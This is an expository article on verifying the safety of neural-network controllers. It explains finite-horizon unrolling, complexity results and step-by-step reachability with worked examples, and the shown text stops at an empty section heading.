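# Finite-horizon unrolling and inductive invariants in the safety verification of learned controllers

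## The closed loop and the two safety questions

Verifying the safety of a learned controller means trying to prove mathematically that a neural network controlling a physical or computer system will never bring that system into a dangerous state. Researchers have trained networks to keep cars apart, warn pilots of collisions, control the rate of Internet traffic and choose drug doses. A proof covers every run from every allowed starting state. There are usually infinitely many such states, so testing can cover only some of the runs.

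Feedback makes it hard to prove that a learned controller is safe. Each action changes the state that the network reads next, so a decision can't be judged without following its consequences. There are two main ways to build the proof. Finite-horizon unrolling follows the system from all its starting states at once, to check whether it can reach a dangerous state within a fixed number of steps. The other way is to find an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state, excludes every dangerous state, and that the system cannot leave in one step. Finding one proves that the system is safe for any number of steps.

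### Plant, controller and control step

The plant is the system under control, in the form of a mathematical model. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as a car's position and speed. The controller is the trained network, a function π that maps the current state to an action π(x). In one control step the controller reads the state and sets the action, and the plant moves to its next state x':

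x' = f(x, π(x))

Here f is the plant's law of motion, and the prime marks the next state, not a derivative. The plant and controller together form the closed loop. Any proof about the closed loop is about the model, and applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate.

Real plants move continuously, while networks act at intervals. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual friendly competition for closed-loop verification tools. In the competition, differential equations describe the plant's motion, and the controller samples the state at a fixed period. The organisers create a step-by-step version by adding to each state its current rate of change multiplied by the step length. A proof about that version covers only the end of each step, so the motion between those instants needs a separate argument.

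Shorter control steps also mean more steps in a given period. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies an aircraft that taxis using a camera. Earlier work had analysed this system with one control action per second. At that rate, a minute of taxiing takes 60 control steps; at ten actions per second, it takes 600.

Wind, friction and sensor error mean that a state rarely has exactly one successor. The usual remedy is a bounded disturbance w, which may take any value in a known set W at each step:

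x' = f(x, π(x), w), with w in W

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use a common special case, x' = x + (F(x) + Bπ(x) + w)δ, where F is the plant's drift, the matrix B describes how the action enters, and δ is the duration of a step. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, also add noise to the measurement, so the controller acts on a slightly wrong reading. They assume known limits on the noise but nothing else about its distribution. A proof must therefore hold for every sequence of disturbances within those limits.

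The start set I contains all states in which the system may begin, and the unsafe set U contains the states it must avoid. The reachable set Rₜ contains every state the closed loop can be in after t steps, starting from a state in I. Thus R₀ = I, and Rₜ₊₁ is the set of all successors of states in Rₜ.

### ReLU networks and network verifiers

Most of the controllers in this literature are feed-forward networks, which pass a vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function to each resulting number. The most common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any fixed choice of which units pass their input and which output zero, the whole network is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network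 is therefore piecewise affine, often with a very large number of pieces.

A network verifier is a program that either proves a property of such a network for all inputs in a set or returns a counterexample. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a toy network of two inputs and one output. To check that the output exceeds 5 on every input, the user queries the verifier for an input whose output is 5 or less. The verifier returns (0, −1), for which the output is 0. If no such input existed, the verifier would report that the query was unsatisfiable, which would prove the property.

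In practice, the program may also run out of time or give up. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on the main contest for these tools. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout or "unknown", and it lost 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce an input that demonstrated it.

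That penalty reflects the priority of soundness. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite yes or no. According to its contest entry, the French tool PyRAT is both sound and complete for ReLU networks, because its output bounds always enclose the true outputs and it eventually settles every query.

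Many fast methods are sound but incomplete because they replace the true set of outputs or states with an overapproximation, a simpler set that contains it. If the overapproximation avoids the unsafe states, so does the true set, and the proof is valid. If it includes unsafe states, the system may be unsafe, or the result may be a false alarm. Branch-and-bound restores completeness for a single network by dividing the problem, for instance by splitting the input set or fixing whether a particular ReLU is on or off, and bounding each part separately. Akinwande and colleagues describe the search as ending when every part has a proof or one part yields a counterexample.

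A network verifier alone checks a single pass through the network. It can prove that a dosing network never prescribes more than a certain amount, but it doesn't model the dose's effect on the body. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues call this the open-loop problem. Closed-loop verification must also model the plant and its repeated interaction with the network.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens while a system runs, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport described this distinction in 1977. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made it exact by treating a run as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it begins with a finite sequence of states that cannot be extended to a run satisfying it. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence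 of states can be extended to a run that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Amir and colleagues give an example of each for Aurora, a neural network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. The safety property is that when Aurora observes excellent conditions, with no lost packets and almost no delay, it should not lower the sending rate at the next step. The liveness property is that if excellent conditions persist, Aurora should always eventually raise the rate. A thousand steps at a steady rate would not refute the liveness property, since the increase may come at the next step.

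"The robot reaches the goal" is a liveness property, but adding a deadline, as in "the robot reaches the goal within 30 steps", makes it a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a run that has not reached the goal by step 30 has violated the requirement and nothing that happens later can change that. The "reach" requirements in closed-loop benchmarks nearly always have deadlines, so the same tools can check them alongside the requirement to avoid obstacles.

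### Bounded and unbounded safety

Since every violation of a safety property happens at some finite step, a search that goes far enough will meet it. The trouble is knowing how far is enough. Write xₜ for the state after t control steps, and let the horizon T be the number of control steps that a proof covers. There are then two questions one can ask:

- **Bounded safety:** for every start x₀ in I and every t from 0 to T, is xₜ outside U?
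- **Unbounded safety:** for every start x₀ in I and every t ≥ 0, is xₜ outside U?

With disturbances, both questions also cover every allowed disturbance sequence. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, state the unbounded question without mentioning time, as whether every reachable state satisfies the safety condition.

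If a system is safe over an unbounded horizon, it is safe up to every bound T. But a proof up to T, however large T is, gives no information about step T+1 unless a further argument connects the later steps to the earlier ones. The first version of whiRL, a tool by Amir and colleagues, had this limitation because it examined only states within a fixed number of steps from the start. It found real violations, but it could prove that important properties held only under very strong assumptions, such as that every run ends after a few steps.

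All 12 problems in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report have a finite time window, which is natural for several of them because the task itself ends. In the navigation problem, a robot has to avoid an obstacle for 6 seconds and be in the goal region at the end. In the aircraft problem, a network called VerticalCAS advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend as another aircraft approaches, and there is nothing left to prove once the two have passed. Even when a task has a natural end, the horizon may be poorly chosen. The two aircraft start 25 seconds from losing their horizontal separation, but the benchmark checks only the first 10 one-second steps.

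The bounded question is the wrong one for a controller that runs indefinitely. The competition's cruise-control problem asks whether a car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead begins to brake. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. A large enough T would cover any trip, since every trip ends, but at the benchmark's control period of 0.1 seconds a one-hour drive is 36,000 control steps, compared with 50 for the 5-second problem.

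Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when its concentration in the blood is too high. The network sets a dose every 12 hours, so two weeks of treatment is only 28 steps. But they wanted a guarantee for any number of doses, and for patients of differing age, weight and kidney function. They argue that tools that follow the loop step by step could not provide this guarantee, because approximation errors compound from one step to the next.

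### A vehicle braking before a wall

A small example shows both questions at work and has an exact solution. A vehicle moves along a line towards a wall at p = 1. Its state is its position p and its speed v, and at each control step

p' = p + v
v' = v + u

where the controller chooses the change of speed u = −0.5v. Two ReLU units are enough to write this controller as a network:

u = −0.5·ReLU(v) + 0.5·ReLU(−v)

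The second term is zero when the speed is forward, and the first term is zero when it is backward. The start set contains all states with p between 0 and 0.1 and v between 0 and 0.4. The unsafe set contains all states with p ≥ 1.

Substituting u into the second equation gives v' = 0.5v, so the speed halves at every step and vₜ = v₀/2ᵗ. The position is the starting position plus all the speeds so far:

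pₜ = p₀ + v₀(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ᵗ⁻¹) = p₀ + 2v₀(1 − 1/2ᵗ)

The sum in brackets never exceeds 2, so a vehicle with speed v travels at most 2v further. The worst start is p₀ = 0.1 and v₀ = 0.4, which gives a limit of 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. The vehicle never passes 0.9, and the answer to both safety questions is yes, with 0.1 to spare. (A liveness property can fail in the same system: a moving vehicle never quite reaches speed zero, because halving a positive number never gives zero.)

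The table follows the worst start, and sets beside it a second controller that brakes more gently, with u = −0.3v.

| Step t | Speed, u = −0.5v | Position, u = −0.5v | Position, u = −0.3v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.976 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.85 | 1.113 |
| 5 | 0.0125 | 0.875 | 1.209 |

With the gentler controller, the vehicle is safe for T = 3 but hits the wall at step 4. An open-loop check would not distinguish the two controllers. For every speed between 0 and 0.4, both networks output a value between −0.2 and 0, so a network verifier would confirm that neither accelerates the vehicle or brakes it harder than 0.2. Whether the vehicle stops in time depends on how the plant responds to those outputs over many steps.

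The warning can also come much later. Suppose the original controller is kept, but a disturbance w of at most 0.001 in either direction acts on the speed, so that v' = 0.5v + w. If w is always 0.001, the speed settles at 0.002 instead of falling to zero, since 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.002, and the vehicle keeps moving forward by that amount at every step. From the worst start, the vehicle is at 0.996 after 50 steps, so a proof of bounded safety with T = 50 would be correct, but by step 53 the vehicle is past the wall.

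## Unrolling the loop into one formula, and why long horizons become intractable

The braking vehicle has an exact solution because its speed halves at every step. A trained network with dozens of ReLUs rarely has one. Bounded model checking works without one by writing every run up to the horizon as a single logical formula and passing it to a solver. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced the method in 1999 in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, and it was used early on to find errors in digital circuits.

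The formula has one variable for the state at each step, and it joins three conditions:

- **Start:** x₀ is in I.
- **Motion:** xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)) for every t from 0 to T−1.
- **Failure:** xₜ is in U for at least one t from 0 to T.

The solver searches for values that meet all three conditions. If such values exist, the formula is satisfiable, and the values give a run from an allowed start to an unsafe state. If none exist, the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves bounded safety up to T. A disturbance adds one more free variable per step, limited to the set W.

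For the braking vehicle with T = 2, the start condition is 0 ≤ p₀ ≤ 0.1 and 0 ≤ v₀ ≤ 0.4. The motion condition contains the plant and the network twice:

u₀ = −0.5·ReLU(v₀) + 0.5·ReLU(−v₀), p₁ = p₀ + v₀, v₁ = v₀ + u₀
u₁ = −0.5·ReLU(v₁) + 0.5·ReLU(−v₁), p₂ = p₁ + v₁, v₂ = v₁ + u₁

The failure condition is p₀ ≥ 1 or p₁ ≥ 1 or p₂ ≥ 1. Since v₀ is never negative, the first line gives v₁ = 0.5v₀, so p₂ = p₀ + 1.5v₀, which is at most 0.7. The formula is unsatisfiable, so the vehicle is safe for two steps.

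*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to networks that control Internet traffic, video streaming and job scheduling. Its tool, whiRL 1.0, which Amir and colleagues later extended, places k copies of the network side by side to form one larger network. The larger network takes k successive states as inputs, and the tool adds constraints that tie each state to the one before. An ordinary network verifier can then handle the query as if it concerned a single network. With k = 3, a toy network with two inputs and one output becomes one with six inputs and three outputs.

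### What the exact formula keeps

An exact formula keeps every later state tied to the start that produced it. In the braking example, p₁ ≥ v₀ = 2v₁, so a vehicle still moving at 0.2 after one step must be at position 0.4 or beyond. A method that stored only the separate ranges of position (0 to 0.5) and speed (0 to 0.2) would lose this link and allow a vehicle at position 0 moving at 0.2, which no start can produce.

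A satisfying assignment also describes a real failure of the model, which an engineer can replay in simulation. For the gentler controller, u = −0.3v, the formula is unsatisfiable at T = 3 and satisfiable at T = 4. At T = 4, the solver might return the worst start and the four steps that lead from it into the wall. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest adding such runs to the training data or writing a rule that overrides the network in those situations.

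Both advantages depend on an exact description of the plant. Where that description is too complex, as it can be for the Internet, whiRL allows every next state that might follow, and perhaps some that never would. The formula then overapproximates the plant's behavior, so a counterexample may be a false alarm.

*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar compromise for plants whose equations contain sines, products or powers. Solvers for ReLU networks accept only linear and piecewise-linear constraints, so OVERT encloses each nonlinear function between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, which stayed within 2% of the function in the experiments. It encodes the network exactly. When the solver returns a counterexample, running the true plant from the same start shows whether the failure is real.

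### What each added step costs

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If a verifier knows that a unit's input x is never negative, it can replace the unit with y = x, and if x is never positive, with y = 0. Neither case costs anything. If x can have either sign, the unit is undetermined and the solver must consider both cases. A common way to write this uses a variable z that is either 0 or 1. When x lies between a negative number a and a positive number b, the constraints

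y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ bz, y ≤ x − a(1 − z)

force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. The unrolled loop then becomes a mixed-integer program, meaning a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. OVERT uses an encoding of this kind and passes the result to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

Each control step adds a full copy of the network, with its own set of possible splits. A controller with 40 ReLUs, unrolled over 50 steps, has 2,000 ReLUs in total, and if all are undetermined there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns. More generally, Eliyahu and colleagues note that using a network with n nodes t times in a row raises the worst case from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ.

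Most of those patterns can never occur. Suppose the state is a single number, the plant is affine and the controller has one hidden layer of 40 ReLUs. One step then has at most 41 affine pieces, because each ReLU can switch at only one point on the line. Each piece can split into at most 41 pieces at the next step, so 50 steps have at most 41⁵⁰ pieces, or about 10⁸⁰. This is far fewer than the 2²⁰⁰⁰ patterns, but still far too many to list.

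Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, proved a related bound for a single network. They convert a network that chooses among a few actions into an equivalent decision tree. If the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed, the tree's size grows only polynomially with the width of the layers. But the number of layers appears in the exponent, and unrolling multiplies that number by T.

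Solvers avoid checking cases one by one when possible. A mixed-integer solver typically begins by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an easy linear problem. If that problem has no solution, the solver can discard all the cases it covers at once. How often this works depends on the bounds a and b. The points (x, y) that satisfy the relaxed constraints form a triangle of area −ab/2, while the true ReLU is two of its sides. Doubling both bounds makes the triangle four times as large, so the linear problem is more likely to have a solution when the original problem has none.

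These bounds tend to get looser in later copies of the network. The quickest way to compute them is interval arithmetic, which computes each quantity's range from the ranges of its inputs. At the first step of the braking example, v₀ lies between 0 and 0.4 and u₀ between −0.2 and 0. Adding these ranges puts v₁ between −0.2 and 0.4. The true range is 0 to 0.2, because the hardest braking happens only at the highest speed, but interval arithmetic treats v₀ and u₀ as unrelated.

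| Step t | True range of vₜ | Range by interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.05 | −0.65 to 0.7 |

The true range halves at every step, while the computed range grows by 50%. In the first copy of the network, both ReLUs are determined. From the second copy on, the computed range includes both signs, so both ReLUs look undetermined, although the vehicle never moves backward. The formula is still exact and the solver will still reach the right answer, but the loose bounds slow it down because it has to rule out cases that a tighter bound would have excluded.

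Tighter bounds take more computation. A verifier can find the exact range of a unit's input by solving one minimisation and one maximisation over everything that comes before it, but in a late copy each of these is nearly as hard as the original problem. Practical tools therefore compute bounds that are tighter than the simplest ones but looser than the exact range.

### Measured running times

The worst case is a poor guide to how long a given problem will take. Sidrane and colleagues tested OVERT on an inverted pendulum, a cart with a rotating weight (known as TORA), a car and a cruise-control system. When OVERT checks directly whether the loop can break its requirement, it unrolls one step at a time and sends the solver a new query at each step. Chang and colleagues instead put the whole horizon into one query, for two standard reinforcement learning problems. In MountainCar, a weak engine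 has to get a car up a hill, and in CartPole, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Chang and colleagues stopped any run that took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours).

| Problem | ReLUs in one copy | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Sidrane and colleagues) | 50 | 25 | proved in 77 seconds |
| TORA, small network (Sidrane and colleagues) | 75 | 15 | proved in 79 seconds |
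| TORA, large network (Sidrane and colleagues) | 300 | 15 | proved in under 9 minutes |
| Cruise control (Sidrane and colleagues) | about 60 | 55 | proved in under 15 minutes |
| MountainCar (Chang and colleagues) | 1 | 38 | over the time limit at any longer horizon |
| CartPole (Chang and colleagues) | several sizes | 10 | over the time limit at any longer horizon |

The large TORA problem has 4,500 ReLUs across its 15 copies, and OVERT solved it in minutes. The MountainCar controller has only one ReLU per copy, but 39 copies were too many. So the number of ReLUs alone doesn't predict the difficulty. The two groups used different plants and solvers, which accounts for some of the gap. OVERT's controllers also output a continuous action, whereas the MountainCar network chooses among left, idle and right by comparing three outputs. That choice adds as many as three cases per step, and a small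 change in the state can switch the action completely.

The way a controller is written down also matters. Chang and colleagues converted the one-ReLU network into an equivalent decision tree with three leaves. The tree makes the same choice in every state, yet the solver could now reach 64 steps instead of 38. It then hit the time limit again. With step-by-step sets, which accept some error in exchange for smaller queries, the same group reached 200 steps on MountainCar and 25 on CartPole. (The MountainCar requirement has a deadline, so it counts as a safety property.)

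OVERT's results also depended on a solver suited to the task. Sidrane and colleagues gave the pendulum and the small TORA problem to dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear arithmetic, which timed out after 12 hours on the pendulum and took about three and a half hours on TORA. A third tool, NNV, represented the reachable states of the same TORA problem as an explicit collection of polytopes (shapes with flat faces). The collection had grown to nearly 2 million polytopes by step 8, and NNV did not finish within 12 hours.

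In these experiments the network's ReLUs slowed the solver much more than the pieces that OVERT had added to describe the plant. The cruise-control run had the longest horizon and a very small start set, in which no variable ranged over more than 1 unit. The small set probably fixed many ReLUs as active or inactive, though Sidrane and colleagues did not report the count. They also used OVERT to compute the actual range of each state variable, which takes two optimisations per variable instead of a yes-or-no check. For the large TORA network this took more than 18 hours. They warn that using only fully unrolled sets would severely limit the horizon, so their tool periodically replaces the accumulated formula with a simple box and restarts from it.

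*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact reachable sets for networks that carry a memory from one step to the next. It represents each set as a hybrid zonotope, a shape described by parameters that vary continuously between −1 and 1, parameters that must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations linking them. Zhang and Xu describe their method as avoiding unrolling because it never builds one large feed-forward network. The same growth appears instead in the description of the set, where each undetermined ReLU adds one two-valued parameter, four continuous ones and three equations.

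Zhang and Xu tested the method on two carts joined by springs and dampers, with one small network as the plant model and another as the controller. The number of undetermined ReLUs was 3 at step 2, then 5, 6 and 9 at steps 3, 4 and 5. The two networks have 12 memory units between them, so most of their ReLUs were determined. Even so, the exact set at step 5 has up to 2⁹, or 512, combinations of its two-valued parameters, and the experiment went no further. The method also lets the user cap the number of ReLUs treated exactly. It ranks the undetermined ReLUs by the area of their triangles, keeps those with the largest triangles exact and replaces each of the others with its triangle. This gives an overapproximation whose number of two-valued parameters no longer grows with the horizon.

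### What complexity theory proves

A better algorithm may exist even when current solvers are slow, so their slowness doesn't prove that a problem is hard. The main theoretical result is from *Reluplex* (2017), in which Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying a single ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in the class.

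Finding a violation is in NP because, once the on-off pattern of the ReLUs is fixed, the remaining problem is linear, and a program can check in polynomial time whether some input fits the pattern and breaks the property. The same holds for an unrolled loop with a piecewise-affine plant, since fixing a pattern for all T copies again leaves a linear problem. Unrolling therefore makes the instance T times larger but keeps it in NP, provided T counts towards the size of the problem.

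NP-completeness does not prove that exponential time is necessary. Whether P = NP is still an open question, and if it is true, all these problems have polynomial-time algorithms. 2ᵗⁿ is the number of cases in a naive search, not a lower bound on every method. Researchers who wanted a stronger statement used to assume the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs time exponential in the number of variables.

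OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the result on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, in a post titled "The Exponential Time Refutation". According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). The hypothesis can therefore no longer support an argument that long horizons must take exponential time. Much less has changed in practice. For 2,000 variables, ignoring constant factors, the new running time still has more than 200 digits, and the algorithm is for 3-SAT, not for ReLU networks.

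Richer questions about the closed loop can be harder than NP. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studies ReLU controllers in environments that may respond in several ways. The properties it considers cover a limited number of steps and can mix "for some response" with "for every response". The paper proves that checking such properties is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It also gives an upper bound of coNEXPTIME, a class that allows exponential time. Plain bounded safety is simpler because it only requires checking whether one bad run exists.

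Akintunde and colleagues proved that reachability in their systems is undecidable when the number of steps is unbounded, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly, however long it runs. The source of this difficulty predates learned controllers. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon showed in 1994 that repeatedly applying a piecewise-affine map to just two numbers can simulate any computer program. Blondel and Tsitsiklis later set out the consequences for control theory.

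The construction treats a program's memory as a long tape of symbols and stores it in two numbers. The digits of one number hold the symbols to the left of the current position, and the digits of the other hold the symbols to the right. Moving along the tape means multiplying one number and dividing the other by a constant, and adding or removing a digit. These operations are affine, and the leading digits determine which one applies, so the whole map is piecewise affine. If the unsafe set contains the states that represent a stopped program, deciding whether the system is safe means deciding whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

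Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but a particular system can still be easy to verify. The braking vehicle, for example, is a piecewise-affine system with two state variables, and a few lines of algebra prove that it stays safe forever.

### When a bounded check is enough

For a system with a finite number N of states, a large enough bounded check answers the unbounded question. The shortest run to an unsafe state never visits the same state twice, since cutting out the loop would make it shorter, so it has at most N−1 steps. If no run fails within N−1 steps, none ever will. A horizon long enough to guarantee this is called a completeness horizon. The smallest one can be far below N−1, because it only has to be long enough to cover the shortest run from the start set to each reachable state.

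This guarantee is often useless in practice. A state of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 18 billion billion, and no solver will unroll a loop that far. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and raising it as time and resources permit. This finds short failures first, but it gives no point at which the user can stop and declare the system safe.

A system with continuous states generally has no completeness horizon that can be computed in advance from its size. For example, the braking vehicle never reaches the wall without a disturbance, but a small disturbance w makes a collision possible. The earliest possible collision is at step 53 when w can be as large as 0.001, step 503 when the limit is 0.0001, and step 5,003 when it is 0.00001, even though the number of state variables and ReLUs is the same in all three cases.

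Continuous states cause a similar problem for liveness. To show that something good never happens, whiRL searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good state, since the system could then repeat that loop forever. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that a violation can also be an endless run that never repeats a state, which a bounded search cannot detect. For example, a moving vehicle under the original braking controller never reaches speed zero, and it never returns to an earlier state because its position always increases. The search for a loop would fail at every k, although the property "the vehicle eventually stops" is false.

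Some continuous systems do allow a bounded check to finish. If every state in Rₜ₊₁ already appears in R₀ to Rₜ, no later step can produce a new state, so a system that is safe up to step t is safe at every later step too. This never happens for the undisturbed braking vehicle. From the worst start, p₀ = 0.1 and v₀ = 0.4, each step brings the vehicle to a state that no allowed start could have reached sooner, because a slower start would have had to begin closer to the wall. Every additional step therefore adds new states to check, even though none lies beyond 0.9.

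## Computing reachable sets step by step, and why the error accumulates

Step-by-step reachability keeps the problem small by working with one set of states at a time. The verifier begins with the start set and computes a second set, which contains every state the loop can be in one control step later. It then drops the start set and repeats the calculation from the second. Each round involves one copy of the network, so the 200th step takes about as much computation as the second. But each round also starts from every state in the current set, including states that the loop can never reach, so errors carry over from step to step.

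### The recursion

Write Next(S) for the set of all successors of the states in S. The true reachable sets satisfy Rₜ₊₁ = Next(Rₜ). With a neural network in the loop, these sets soon become too complicated to compute, so the verifier computes simpler sets S₀, S₁, S₂, … such that

S₀ ⊇ I and Sₜ₊₁ ⊇ Next(Sₜ)

where A ⊇ B means that A contains B. Every Sₜ then contains Rₜ. This holds at the start, and if Sₜ contains Rₜ, then Next(Sₜ) contains Next(Rₜ), which is Rₜ₊₁. If all the sets up to step T avoid U, the system is safe up to T. If one of them touches U, that may be a false alarm, and the calculation gives no run to replay that would settle the matter.

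Each step takes about the same amount of computation because a simple set has a description of fixed size. A box in n dimensions takes 2n numbers to describe, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. In the step-by-step method of Chang and colleagues, each query contains only s copies of the network, where s is much smaller than the horizon T. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls analysis one step at a time "concrete" and analysis that represents several steps at once "symbolic". Symbolic analysis is usually tighter but harder to scale.

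*Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of error: one from the shape of the enclosing set, and one from propagating the set through the loop. The second arises from the network's nonlinear units, the loss of the connection between state and action, and, for a continuous-time plant, its differential equations.

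### Relaxing the network's nonlinear units

A verifier can push a whole set through a network quickly by replacing each nonlinear unit with two straight lines, one above the true function and one below it. Everett and colleagues build their method on such bounds. For a ReLU whose input x lies between −1 and 1, the lowest straight line that stays above the function is (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper bound is 0.5.

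For an input between a negative number a and a positive number b, the gap at zero is −ab/(b − a). A unit whose input can have only one sign has no gap. A wide gap in a first-layer unit widens the input ranges of units in the next layer, which widens their gaps too.

The quickest method drops the lines and passes only a range of values from layer to layer. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports that in normally trained networks, these ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by positive and negative weights, and many of the resulting terms cancel for a single input, but the widths of ranges always add. If x and y each lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as either.

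### Losing the link between state and action

Even with exact bounds on the network's output, a tool can lose accuracy when it combines the action with the state. The simplest procedure finds the range of possible actions and applies all of it to every state in the set. *ReachNN* (2019) criticises earlier tools for working this way because doing so discards the action's dependence on the state at each control step. Everett and colleagues point out that a controller would rarely apply both of its extreme actions in the same state.

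This error alone is enough to cause a false alarm for the braking vehicle. As in the earlier interval calculation, treating u as independent of v makes the computed range of speeds grow by half at every step. The calculation allows a vehicle moving at 0.4 that doesn't brake, and one moving at 0 that brakes by 0.2 and ends up reversing. At the next step the controller would push the reversing vehicle forward by 0.1, but the calculation also applies that push to the vehicle moving at 0.4, which raises its speed to 0.5.

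| Step t | Highest v, u independent of v | Highest p, u independent of v | Highest v, u = −0.5v kept | Highest p, u = −0.5v kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

If u is treated as independent of v, the computed set extends past the wall at p = 1 by step 3, although no real run has gone beyond p = 0.8 by then. By step 20, the computed range of speeds is about 1,330 wide, while the true range is less than a millionth wide.

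Everett and colleagues keep the link between the state and the network's output by bounding that output between two linear functions of the state, instead of between two numbers. They substitute these functions into the plant's equation before finding the largest and smallest next state. In the braking example, v is never negative, so both functions equal −0.5v and the next speed is v − 0.5v = 0.5v. The upper bound on position is then exact at every step and never exceeds 0.9.

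This better calculation still stores position and speed as two separate ranges, so unlike an exact formula, it loses the link between them. That does no harm here, because the state with the farthest forward position also has the highest speed, and the vehicle can actually reach that state. The false alarm therefore came entirely from treating u separately from v.

### The wrapping effect

A tool that stores every set as a box must enclose the result of each step in a new box, even if it computes that result exactly. If the result is a tilted square, the new box also includes four corners outside the square. The next step moves those corners along with everything else, and the box around them is larger still. Ramon Moore described this problem, now called the wrapping effect, in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*.

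A rotation shows it with no network and no other source of error. Start with the square in which x and y both lie between −1 and 1, and turn it by 45° at each step:

x' = (x − y)/√2
y' = (x + y)/√2

The largest x' is 2/√2 = √2, at the corner x = 1, y = −1. The largest y' is also √2, so the new box has a half-width of √2. Each repetition of the calculation multiplies the half-width by √2.

| Step | Half-width of the computed box | Largest true coordinate |
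|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1 |

Rotation preserves distance from the centre, and the corners of the square start at a distance of √2, so no true coordinate can exceed √2. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. The box at step 1 is the best one possible, but the error grows because step 2 takes that box as its input instead of the true rotated square.

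Bent sets cause a different problem, which tilting the box cannot solve. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) works through an old example in which x stays constant and y changes at the rate x². The start set is the line segment with y = 0 and x between −1 and 1. After one unit of time, the segment has become the curve y = x². Its endpoints are (−1, 1) and (1, 1), so any convex set that contains the curve also contains the point (0, 1) halfway between them. Every point on the curve differs from (0, 1) by at least 0.618 in x or y. Boxes, tilted boxes and polytopes are all convex, so they all have this error, even with exact arithmetic.

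Many small boxes together can follow the curve, but the number needed rises quickly as the tolerance shrinks. Zhang and Yap's algorithm used 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for a tolerance of 0.02. ReLU controllers also produce nonconvex sets. The network applies one affine function on one side of a switching line and another on the other side, so a set that crosses the line comes out folded.

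### Integrating the plant's equations

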